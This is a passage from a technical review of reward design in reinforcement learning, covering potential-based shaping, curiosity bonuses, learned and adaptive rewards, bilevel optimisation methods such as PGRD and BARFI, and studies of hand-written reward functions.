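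The converse concerns bonuses that must be safe in every environment, so other bonuses may still be safe in a particular environment that the designer knows well.

### Shaping as a starting guess

Potential-based shaping has the same effect on a Q-learner as changing its initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by the potential Φ(s).

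In the example with A and B, suppose the shaped learner starts with all its estimates at zero and moves from A to B, where it receives no original reward. The target for its estimate for A is 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, so the error is 9. The unshaped learner starts with estimates of 0 for A and 10 for B. For the same move, its target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its error is also 9. Wiewiora proved by induction that the two learners make identical corrections as long as they have the same experiences.

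They also choose actions in the same way. Their estimates in a given state always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action, and most methods of choosing actions depend only on how the estimates for different actions compare by subtraction. These methods include always taking the action with the highest estimate, usually taking that action but occasionally a random one, and the exponential rule used in earlier examples. A designer whose agent keeps its estimates in a table can therefore set the initial values instead of changing the rewards. Shaping rewards may still be useful in continuous environments, where there is no table to fill in.

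This explains why subtracting 8 from every reward in the earlier three-action example made a greedy Q-learner try all three actions and settle on the best one. When γ = 0.9, a potential of 80 in every state gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 80 − 80 = −8 at each step. The subtraction was therefore equivalent to starting with estimates of 80, which were optimistic because the highest true value was 70.

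For the same reason, a badly chosen potential can slow learning down, even though the theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need exponential time to find a goal, whereas optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments.

The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, V*(s), the return the best policy would earn from there. Under the original rewards of 10, 6 and 3, the only state has a value of 100. Shaping adds 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 to each reward, which gives 0, −4 and −7. In general, this potential makes the expected shaped reward zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so an agent that considers only its next reward acts optimally.

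Designers would have to solve the task to calculate V* exactly, so in practice they use a rough estimate. Ng, Harada and Russell tested a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential, so a square eight steps away had a potential of −10. They also tried a potential half as large. In another grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Klassen concludes that potentials can help designers find useful bonuses in practice.

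### Endings, changing potentials and games

The proof assumed that the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If an episode ends after a few steps, this term can be large, and it depends on where the agent finishes. Suppose an agent in A can end the episode by going to B, which is worth nothing, or to C, which is worth 5. With γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = Φ(C) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, going to B earns a bonus of 9, and the episode ends before any later step can cancel it. The agent therefore chooses B. Setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition of a potential function.

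A designer may also want to change the potential during training, for example as the estimate of V* improves. Lidayan and colleagues credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) and Forbes and colleagues (2024) with extending the theorem to this case. The terms still cancel if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Suppose the potential of B drops from 10 to 4 while the agent is there. If only 4 is then subtracted when the agent goes back to A, the round trip adds 9 − 0.9 × 4 = 5.4 to the agent's return instead of 0.

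The same argument shows why potential-based shaping doesn't change the Nash equilibria of a game. Shaping shifts an agent's return by the same constant whatever policies it and the others follow, so the agent gains exactly as much from changing its policy as it would without shaping. But shaping also acts like a change in the agents' initial estimates, so if a game has several equilibria, it can affect which one they reach.

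### Other harmless changes

Skalse and colleagues catalogue the changes to a reward function that preserve the set of optimal policies. One is to multiply all rewards by the same positive number. But a change that preserves only the order of the rewards can change which policy is best. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, rewards of 3 and then 3 have a return of 5.7, while 5 and then 0 have a return of 5. If the designer squares every reward, the returns become 17.1 and 25, so the second sequence is now better.

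When the reward depends on the next state, the designer can also redistribute it among an action's possible outcomes without changing the best policy, as long as the average stays the same. Suppose an action succeeds half the time and earns 6 for success and 4 for failure. Changing these rewards to 10 and 0 keeps the average at 5. But if the agent later works somewhere the action succeeds only 10% of the time, the original rewards average 4.2 and the new ones 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the transition probabilities change for every state and action, then for any policy, some redistribution makes it look optimal. Designers who train a robot in a simulator and then use it in the real world therefore risk changing the best policy if they redistribute rewards this way, but not if they use potential-based shaping.

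For a single known environment, Skalse and colleagues describe every harmless change. The designer may assign a new value Ψ(s) to each state and then choose any rewards R′ for which

E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. In the three-action example, let Ψ = 50. The reward for a must then be 50 − 45 = 5, while b and c can have any rewards below 5, such as 1 and 4. This reverses the order of b and c, which potential-based shaping could never do. The additional freedom has a price, because the designer needs to know the transition probabilities and the optimal actions in every state.

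### Curiosity and the value of information

Researchers often reward agents for visiting new states, varying their actions, or seeing things they failed to predict. These bonuses, known as intrinsic motivation, aren't tied to a particular task and can distract an agent from its own. In the "noisy TV" problem, an agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a television that changes channels at random and watches it forever. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem covers potentials that depend only on the current state, so it doesn't apply directly to these bonuses, which depend on what the agent has already seen.

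Lidayan and colleagues put curiosity and shaping into one framework by treating the agent's knowledge as part of its situation. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, the agent starts with a probability distribution over the environments it might be in. The state consists of the physical state s and the history h of everything the agent has observed. A BAMDP policy chooses actions based on past experience, so it is itself a learning algorithm, and the best one explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

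The value of a state in this process has two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀),

where h₀ is the initial history, before the agent has learned anything. The part in brackets is the value of information. Exploring an empty section of a maze has a positive value of information because it leaves a smaller area to search, but watching the television has none. Lidayan and colleagues call the other part the value of opportunity, which is what the physical state would be worth to an agent with only its initial beliefs. Bonuses for novelty signal the value of information, while bonuses for getting closer to a known goal signal the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the agent when it is a poor guide to either.

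Potentials can also depend on the history. The bonus for the step that turns history h into h′ is then γφ(h′) − φ(h). Lidayan and colleagues proved that a bonus function is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm if and only if it has this form. The proof again relies on cancellation, but proving the converse is more complicated than in the original theorem because the history includes rewards.

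They tested this with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer program trains an inner agent to learn well across a range of tasks. The inner agent had ten pulls on a slot machine with two arms. One arm paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent wasn't told which was which. Early in training, the agents switched between arms too much, so the researchers counted how often the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first. When they used this count as a potential, the outer program found good agents sooner and still reached the optimal strategy. When they added the count directly to the reward as a bonus, the outer program settled on agents that stuck with that arm even when it was the bad one.

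Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a further condition, because the agent seeks a good policy within each episode while its history keeps growing across episodes. If an episode starts with history h and ends N steps later with history h′, the shaped return is the original return minus φ(h) plus γ^N φ(h′). The last term depends on what the agent does, and it shouldn't be set to zero because information keeps its value after an episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues require a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. For any small amount ε, such a potential eventually rises by no more than ε. From then on, the bonuses can raise one policy's return relative to another's by at most ε, so a policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the best original return. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. It also assumes that episodes have equal length, so if one ends early,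 the agent should receive the remaining shaping rewards at the last step.

In a simple example, an agent chooses among 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. Lidayan and colleagues used the number of different levers tried so far as the potential. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and then settled on the right one. With a bonus for varied behaviour over the last ten pulls, it kept switching between the right lever and others, because switching continued to earn the bonus.

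They also tested Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough momentum to reach a flag. The car receives −1 at every step for up to 200 steps. The researchers compared three uses of its displacement, which is its distance from the bottom of the valley:

- As a direct bonus, displacement made the car climb further at first, but it then learned to avoid the flag and collect more bonuses.
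- As an ordinary potential, displacement did no harm but didn't help either. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the car pays back its bonus whenever it rolls downhill, which it has to do to gain momentum.
- With the greatest displacement so far as a history-based potential, smoothed to ignore lucky runs, the car learned to reach the flag sooner.

The potential in the third test can't fall, so the car loses very little reward by rolling back. Two of the three designs preserved the best policy but only one improved learning, so a guarantee about the best policy isn't enough by itself. These are small problems, however, and a person had to choose a suitable potential for each.

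Lidayan and colleagues also suggest a fix for curiosity rewards based on prediction errors. The designer can use an ordinary potential to reward states that look new and a history-based potential to reward improvements in prediction. The history-based potential records the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of test cases, and watching a random television can't keep improving that accuracy. The ordinary potential may be higher in front of the television, but the agent can't gain by staying there.

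### Sparse rewards that still guide

A good potential usually gives almost every step some positive or negative reward, which makes the resulting reward function hard for people to read. That reward function meets Devidze's criteria of invariance and informativeness, but not the third, interpretability. Hand-written rewards for subgoals are easy to read and give frequent guidance, but they can change the best policy. Devidze developed the ExpRD method to meet all three criteria.

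In ExpRD, a teacher who already knows the optimal policy can give rewards in only a few states besides the goal. Every policy that is optimal under the new rewards must also be optimal under the original ones. This is weaker than the guarantee for potential-based shaping, because some of the original optimal policies may no longer be optimal under the new rewards.

Within these limits, the teacher makes the rewards as informative as possible. Informativeness depends on how clearly an agent that looks only h steps ahead can see that the right action is better. Let δ_h(s, a) be the amount by which the target action beats action a in state s over h steps, and let δ*(s, a) be the true long-run gap under the original reward. The design loses

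max(0, δ*(s, a) − δ_h(s, a))

for each state, wrong action and horizon. In the experiments, h took the values 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Potential-based shaping with Φ = V* has a loss of zero, since every gap is already visible at every horizon. ExpRD accepts some loss in exchange for fewer rewards. It chooses the states one at a time, each time adding the one that improves the design most, and it finds the best rewards for each candidate set by convex optimisation.

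Devidze tested ExpRD on two navigation tasks. One of them, ROOM, is a 7 × 7 grid divided into four rooms, with a reward of 10 for leaving through the goal corner and nothing anywhere else. The agent was a Q-learner whose moves went wrong 10% of the time, and each result is an average over 40 runs. A hand-written design that gave +1 for right actions and −1 for wrong ones in five important states led to suboptimal behaviour. ExpRD avoided this problem when it chose the rewards for the same five states. When it also chose the states, three were enough for about the same performance as those five.

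In LINEK, an agent moves along a line from 0 to 1. It has to pick up a key between 0.1 and 0.2 and carry it to a goal between 0.9 and 1, where it earns 10. The agent failed to learn the task from the original reward. To design a new reward, Devidze divided the line into 20 sections, which gives 40 states when combined with whether the agent has the key. Rewards in only five of these states, plus the goal, improved learning substantially. One was a large reward for picking up the key.

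Devidze argues that reward design can be useful even when the teacher already knows the optimal policy, because the learner may be a person, for example someone playing an educational game or training in a surgical simulator. The teacher can't program the policy into a person as it could with an artificial agent. A person still has to practise, and benefits from rewards that are easy to understand.

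### Rewards that adapt to the learner

ExpRD sets the rewards once, but the guidance a learner needs changes as it improves. Devidze's second method, ExpAdaRD, redesigns the rewards during training. It favours rewards that separate good actions from bad ones where the learner currently needs help, and gives more weight to states that both the learner and the target policy visit often.

In the three-action example, the Q-values are 100, 96 and 93. Suppose the learner picks a and b equally often and never picks c. Devidze's measure is then proportional to the difference between the designed rewards for a and b. The reward for c would affect the measure only if the learner began to choose c.

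In both ROOM and LINEK, learners improved faster with ExpAdaRD than with the original reward, with ExpRD, or with rewards that only had to preserve the best policy. The advantage in ROOM was larger for a group of five learners with different bad habits, such as choosing wrong actions half the time at certain doorways. To keep the rewards readable, Devidze required them to be constant within each of ten regions in ROOM and to follow a small decision tree in LINEK.

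Both methods need a teacher who knows a good policy. A third method, ExploRS, lets the agent design its own rewards. It adds two terms to the original reward:

R(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + λ/√N(s).

The last term is an exploration bonus that shrinks as N(s) grows, where N(s) is roughly the number of visits to s. The middle term is a learned reward. When an action leads to a higher original return than usual for that state, the agent raises the learned reward for that action relative to the others. The agent can't start doing this until it has found some original reward, which the exploration bonus helps it do.

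Devidze proved that the two terms work much better together than separately in the corridor described at the start of this section. The goal is n₁ steps to the right, and there are n₂ useless squares to the left. The table shows how many steps a simplified learner needs to find the best policy.

| Added rewards | Steps needed | With n₁ = 20 and n₂ = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
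| Learned reward only | at least 2^(n₁ − 1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Exploration bonus only | n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most n₁ + n₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

With the bonus alone, the agent keeps exploring after it has found the goal. The learned reward lets it use the discovery at once. Devidze also ran experiments on a corridor, ROOM and LINEK, including versions with small rewards in the wrong places, and found that ExploRS sped up learning even when rewards were rare or misleading. But unlike the two methods with a teacher, ExploRS doesn't constrain the learned reward to keep the best policy the same.

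Adaptive rewards are now common. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of them, which draw on sources such as human feedback, demonstrations, the agent's own value estimates and large pretrained models. The classical guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy is for a fixed potential, and Bahrpeyma examines when such guarantees still hold in modern deep reinforcement learning.

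Some common techniques can break the cancellation that the proof depends on. Many programs limit rewards to the range from −1 to 1. In the example with A and B, this would turn 9 and −10 into 1 and −1. The round trip would then earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent would again gain by going in circles. Replay buffers, which store past steps so that the agent can learn from them repeatedly, can also break the cancellation. If the potential has changed since the agent stored a step, the saved bonus no longer matches the new ones.

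How fast the rewards should change is an open question. A learner may struggle to keep up if its rewards change too quickly, so Devidze updated the learner's policy more often than the rewards. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of learning as unresolved.

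## Giving a limited agent a different goal from its designer's

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but this is little help to an agent that can't find or follow that policy. The agent may have too little time to learn, or a poor model of its environment. Such an agent can sometimes achieve more of what the designer values by pursuing a goal that would be wrong for a better agent.

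### The optimal reward problem

In the general reward design problem, Singh and colleagues called the designer's measure of success "fitness", by analogy with evolution. The optimal reward is the available one that leads an agent learning from it to the highest expected fitness over its lifetime. If fitness itself is one of the available rewards, the optimal reward can't do worse than fitness. Singh and colleagues used simulations to test whether the optimal reward does better.

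In their hungry–thirsty world, an agent lives on a 6 × 6 grid with barriers. One corner has food and another has water, and the corners vary between environments. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

The agent was a Q-learner with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of them. The best was:

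| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row has the most influence on its behaviour. That row penalises thirst by 0.04 per step, although fitness depends only on food. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties gave any improvement, and 0.04 gave the most. Some other rewards kept the agent from being thirsty far more often, but it then ate too rarely.

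With enough time, a Q-learner rewarded only for food could learn that drinking leads to eating, but it would have to learn this again in each new environment. The thirst penalty makes drinking worthwhile from the start, so the agent only has to learn where the water is.

In a second experiment, food appeared in boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step lifetime. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent practised opening boxes and could eat as soon as food appeared. Singh, Lewis and colleagues compare this to play in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They note that a potential-based bonus for opening boxes might not have worked, because its influence fades as the agent learns and could have disappeared before the food arrived.

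### Which agents benefit

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, proposed that a different goal helps because it makes up for an agent's limits. They compared six types of agent, which differ in their reward and in how freely the designer can choose their other settings, such as planning depth or learning rate:

| Reward | Designer's usual settings | Best settings within the limits | Best settings without limits |
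|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's own | A | B | C |
| The best available | D | E | F |

Each step right or down gives the designer more options, so the best achievable performance can't fall. The central claim is that E often beats B, so a different goal can help even after the designer has tuned everything else.

They also conjectured that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different goal. The paper words this as a comparison between E and F, but the reasoning concerns C and F, and *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) states it that way. Without limits, the designer can choose any rule for turning past experience into actions, including the one that scores best on the designer's own goal, so changing the reward can't improve the score.

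The best settings usually can't be found exactly, so the experiments compared agents of type A with approximations to type D. In the first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see the worm's location and learned a model of its environment, but it could plan only d steps ahead, and the worm could be up to eight steps away. When the worm was more than d steps away, a reward for eating gave the bird no reason to prefer any direction.

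Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently. The designed reward was

w₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. They searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird acted at random whatever its reward, and at depth 8 or more the designer's own reward was already optimal. In between, the designed reward helped a great deal. In some cases it was worth at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

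In the second experiment, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see the worm only when standing on it. It also treated what it saw as the complete state, so it did not remember which corridors it had just checked.

| Agent | Worms per step | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Best designed reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
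| Unbounded agent that remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

Under the designer's own reward, the bird did far worse than one acting at random. Its model recorded how often the worm had been at the end of each corridor, so it kept predicting food in places the bird had just found empty. As a result, the bird kept returning to the same place.

The recency bonus breaks this habit. The bonus for an action grows with the time since the bird last took it, from 0 after one step to half the maximum after two and 90% of the maximum after ten. After the bird visits one corridor, the others therefore offer a larger bonus, so it searches them systematically instead of wandering. A bonus based on the total number of visits would fade permanently, but the recency bonus recovers, so the bird keeps exploring as the worm moves. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, because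 the bonus had to be large enough to outweigh the model's false predictions.

Another bird had a location sensor that couldn't tell apart the two squares of a dark room. With the designer's own reward, it kept going in and out of the room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues penalized it for being where its model made errors, and it learned to walk around the room. Its score rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. Almost the same weights also worked in a different environment, where a fan blew the bird off course in a way its model couldn't represent. This suggests that a designed reward can carry over to a new environment if the agent has similar limits there.

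Potential-based shaping can't always provide this kind of help. Sorg showed that for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, shaping is equivalent to adding an estimate of future reward at the last step of the plan. Other rewards can also correct mistakes earlier in the plan. They did better than shaping in a marble maze and in a version of Othello where the agent looked 16 moves ahead, but had no clear advantage in Othello when it looked 32 moves ahead.

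### Learning the reward while the agent acts

These early studies tested candidate rewards by running a simulation for each one. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) introduced Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), which improves the reward during a single lifetime. PGRD treats planning as a function that turns rewards into behaviour, and calculates how a small change in the reward would change that behaviour.

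The designed reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, such as eating and recency. PGRD repeats these steps:

1. The agent plans d steps ahead with the current weights, which gives each action a a score Q(a).
2. It picks an action with probability μ(a), proportional to e^(τQ(a)), where τ sets how strongly it favours high scores.
3. It receives r, the designer's own reward, and sees what happens next.
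4. PGRD calculates g, the rate at which the logarithm of μ(a) changes with each weight. It adds this to a fading record of earlier steps, z ← βz + g.
5. It updates the weights, w ← w + α(rz − λw), and the agent updates its memory of recent actions.

Here α is the step size, β sets how quickly the record fades, and λ keeps the weights from growing without limit. If the designer's reward arrives soon after certain actions, PGRD changes the weights to make those actions more likely.

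The gradient in step 4 is

g = τ × [∇Q(a) − Σ_b μ(b) ∇Q(b)],

where the sum runs over all actions b. The agent can find ∇Q while it plans, because

∇Q_d(o, a) = f(o, a) + γ × (the expected ∇Q_(d−1) for the best action at the next observation).

This is the usual planning calculation with features in place of rewards, so ∇Q is the agent's expected discounted total of each feature.

Suppose there is one feature, recency, with a weight of 0. Two actions lead to plans that collect 0.9 and 0.5 of it. Both actions score 0, so the agent is equally likely to pick either. If τ = 1 and the agent picks the first, then g = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. If it then receives a reward of 1 from the designer, with α = 0.1, λ = 0 and an empty record, the weight on recency rises by 0.02.

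Sorg and colleagues proved that under certain technical conditions the weights converge, typically to a local optimum. They tested PGRD in a version of the corridor world where moves failed 10% of the time and food was never more than six steps away. PGRD improved the results at every planning depth below 6. At depth 6 it gave no benefit, as the conjecture about unlimited agents predicts.

With a separate weight for each combination of observation and action, agents approached the best possible score however many steps ahead they planned. With a few recency features, agents that planned three to five steps ahead learned faster, but those that planned fewer than three never reached the best score.

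PGRD also worked when the model left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but agents of every planning depth still reached the best score. Sorg and colleagues proved that if the reward has a separate weight for each observation and action, the weights can be set to produce any desired policy, however wrong the model is.

### Choosing the reward at one level and the policy at another

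Many later methods train a neural network policy with parameters θ on a learned reward r_w with parameters w. This is a bilevel problem in which the inner level trains the policy on r_w and the outer level adjusts w to improve the trained policy's score on the designer's own reward r.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) looks ahead by one policy update. Let J_r(θ) be the expected return of policy θ under reward r. The method alternates between

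θ′ = θ + α ∇J_(r + r_w)(θ) and

w′ = w + α′ × (∂θ′/∂w) × ∇J_r(θ′).

The first line trains the policy on the sum of the original and learned rewards. The second changes the learned reward in the direction that would have made the policy update more useful for earning the original reward. Devidze notes that this calculation works only for agents that learn by policy gradients. ExploRS avoids this restriction by approximating the calculation with a simplified learner that plans a few steps ahead.

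One update may say little about where training will end. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, instead calculate how a change in the reward would affect the fully trained policy. Their method, BARFI, starts with the original reward r and a designer's hint r_aux, which may be good or bad, and combines them as

r_w(s, a) = w₁(s, a) + w₂(s) r(s, a) + w₃(s) r_aux(s, a).

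It then looks for the w and the training discount factor γ′ that maximise

J_r(θ*) − λγ′, where θ* is the policy that results from training on r_w with discount γ′.

The penalty on γ′ favours rewards that guide even a short-sighted learner, since an agent with a low discount factor needs feedback soon after each action. The outer level can set a harmful hint's weight to zero.

To adjust w, BARFI has to know how θ* depends on it. At the end of training, the average policy update Δ is zero. If w changes slightly, θ* has to shift so that Δ stays at zero, which gives

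dJ/dw = −(dJ/dθ*) × H⁻¹ × A,

where H is the rate at which Δ changes with the policy parameters, and A is the rate at which it changes with the reward parameters. Suppose, for example, that there is one parameter of each kind and Δ = w − 2θ. Training ends at θ* = w/2. Here H = −2 and A = 1, so −H⁻¹A = ½, which is how fast θ* rises with w. Inverting H directly would be too slow for a large network, so BARFI approximates the result.

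Gupta and colleagues tested hints of different quality in Mountain Car and in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 500 steps. Higher scores are better.

| Method | CartPole, good hints | CartPole, bad hints | Mountain Car, good hints | Mountain Car, partly useful hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adding the hints to the reward | 498.9 | 9.04 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
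| Using the hints as a potential | 8.98 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI did slightly worse than simple addition when the CartPole hints were good, but it also did well when they were bad. In a grid world with a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the centre square, BARFI learned to penalise the agent for going there.

The last row doesn't test Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, because most of these hints depended on the agent's actions. If such a hint is used as the potential and is worth 1, an agent that follows it at every step receives an extra reward of γ − 1 per step, or −0.1 if γ = 0.9. Good hints can therefore discourage good actions, and bad hints can accidentally help.

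The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't automatically apply to bilevel methods. Bahrpeyma notes that a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues, which learns how much weight to give a shaping reward, has no such guarantee. BARFI relies on measured results instead of a theorem, and it assumes that training converges and that the original reward is correct.

Researchers have since studied the bilevel problem in more general forms. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the problem isn't well defined if several policies are equally good under the designed reward but differ in their value to the designer. The designer then needs a rule for which of these policies to expect. A principal who pays an agent has a similar problem when the agent is indifferent between actions. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning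 with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of data these methods need.

Other recent work changes what the outer level measures. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent trains in one set of environments, and a search adjusts its reward to improve the agent's score in separate validation environments. This guards against rewards that work only in the training environments. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) applies the two-level approach to generative models. The inner level trains a model on a reward, and the outer level looks for the reward whose trained model assigns the highest probability to the observed examples.

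### When the agent becomes more capable

A reward that makes up for an agent's limits may become harmful when those limits disappear. Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment shows how suddenly the best reward can change. An agent on a 6 × 6 grid can eat worms where it finds them, or carry one worm at a time past barriers and use it to catch a fish. A worm is worth 0.04 to the designer and a fish 1. The agent learns to eat worms easily but needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

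For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best designed reward function gives the agent a large reward for eating worms and a large penalty for eating fish. The agent could learn to fish in that time, but it wouldn't live long enough to make up for what it lost while learning. At 26,000 steps, the best reward function instead rewards eating fish and penalises eating worms. The switch comes at a longer lifetime if the agent takes more random actions, because it is then more likely to eat the worm on the way to the fish.

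Suppose a faster learner receives the reward designed for a lifetime of 25,000 steps. An agent that eats worms earns the designer about 0.04 per step, or 1,000 in total. To catch up by step 26,000 after 12,000 steps of learning, fishing has to earn about 0.074 per step. An agent that could fish from the start would earn about 1,850 in 25,000 steps. But the designed reward penalises fish, so the faster learner would still eat worms and earn only 1,000.

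A reward that corrects for a faulty model has a similar weakness, because it can cause mistakes after the model is fixed. Suppose a bridge is worth 6 to the designer and a road is worth 5, but a robot's model gives the bridge a value of only 2. A bonus of 4 for crossing the bridge leads the robot to the right choice. If someone later fixes the model but leaves the bonus in place, the robot values the bridge at 10 and still chooses correctly. But if flooding then reduces the bridge's true value to 3, the robot values it at 7 and crosses when it should take the road.

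Sorg cites a human parallel from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Many people remain afraid of a snake even after they learn that it is harmless. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution gave people a general fear of snakes because people are bad at telling dangerous snakes from harmless ones.

Some designed rewards adjust as the agent improves. The dark-room penalty depends on the measured error of the bird's model, so it would shrink if the model became accurate. A fixed penalty for entering the room would keep the bird out even after it learned to find its way through. The recency bonus does not adjust, so a bird that learned to remember where it had looked would still be rewarded for repeating old actions.

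A designer can also keep updating the reward, as PGRD does, but the agent may improve faster than the reward changes. The designer must also keep measuring the agent's performance by the original reward. If that reward is a poor guide to the true objective, a more capable agent may exploit the difference, and the reward updates will reinforce that behaviour.

Testing rewards on a fixed set of tasks may not reveal which ones will keep working. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studies how well rewards found by search transfer to new tasks and withstand tampering. Two of the selected rewards were indistinguishable on the tasks used to select them, so those results gave no reason to prefer either one elsewhere.

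Even when a designed reward works, finding it takes computing power that could instead go into improving the agent. For a simulated two-link arm that had to swing its tip above a line, Sorg, Singh and Lewis found that changing the reward often helped more than further tuning how finely the agent represented its state. But Sorg left it to future work to fully compare the benefits of designing a reward with the computing power it takes.

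## Writing reward functions by hand and with language models

Most of the methods so far start from something the designer can state exactly, such as a target policy or an original reward. Many practitioners have neither. They know roughly what good driving looks like, so they list things they can measure and give each one a weight. The driving simulator CARLA, for example, came out in 2017 with this reward for each step:

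Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres and Δv is the change in speed in km/h. Δc is the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs and Δo are the changes in how much of the car is on the pavement and in the opposite lane.

Designers usually find such weights by trial and error. As Knox describes it in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the designer writes a reward function, picks a learning algorithm, trains an agent and looks at its behaviour. If the behaviour is wrong, the designer changes the reward and trains again. In a survey of 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

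### Rewards that fit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward function that works with one learning algorithm also works with others. They used a version of the hungry–thirsty world, in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. Episodes last 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

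They first trained Q-learners on 5,196 reward functions and varied the discount factor or the learning rate. The ranking of the reward functions under one setting was almost unrelated to their ranking under another. The rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents that trained on it averaged about 47 points per episode with a discount factor of 0.8, but 6 with a discount factor of 0.99.

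Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared 107 reward functions under Q-learning and three algorithms that use neural networks. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation between the two rankings of the reward functions was below 0.15. One reward function earned about 28 points per episode with the algorithm DDQN and 3 with A2C.

The researchers then watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, work on the same problem for an hour. Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and could win a $10 bonus if the resulting agent was among the ten best. Each participant tried about four reward functions on average.

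Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function that ranked behaviours wrongly. When food and water were far apart, the policy that maximised their reward function scored lower than the best possible policy. Five of these reward functions failed even when food and water were close together.

Booth and colleagues checked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward function that scored at least 4 points per episode more than their final choice with one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward function that scored about 28 points per episode with DDQN and submitted one that scored 0.2. But 4 points is a small margin in an episode of 200 steps, and participants counted as overfitting even if their final choice did worse with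 only one of the three algorithms. Overfitting was therefore common in this group, but it may not usually have been severe.

Most of the invalid rewards came from a simple misunderstanding. Of the participants, 83% gave each state a number according to how good it seemed, and few considered how the rewards would add up. One of them chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
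| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

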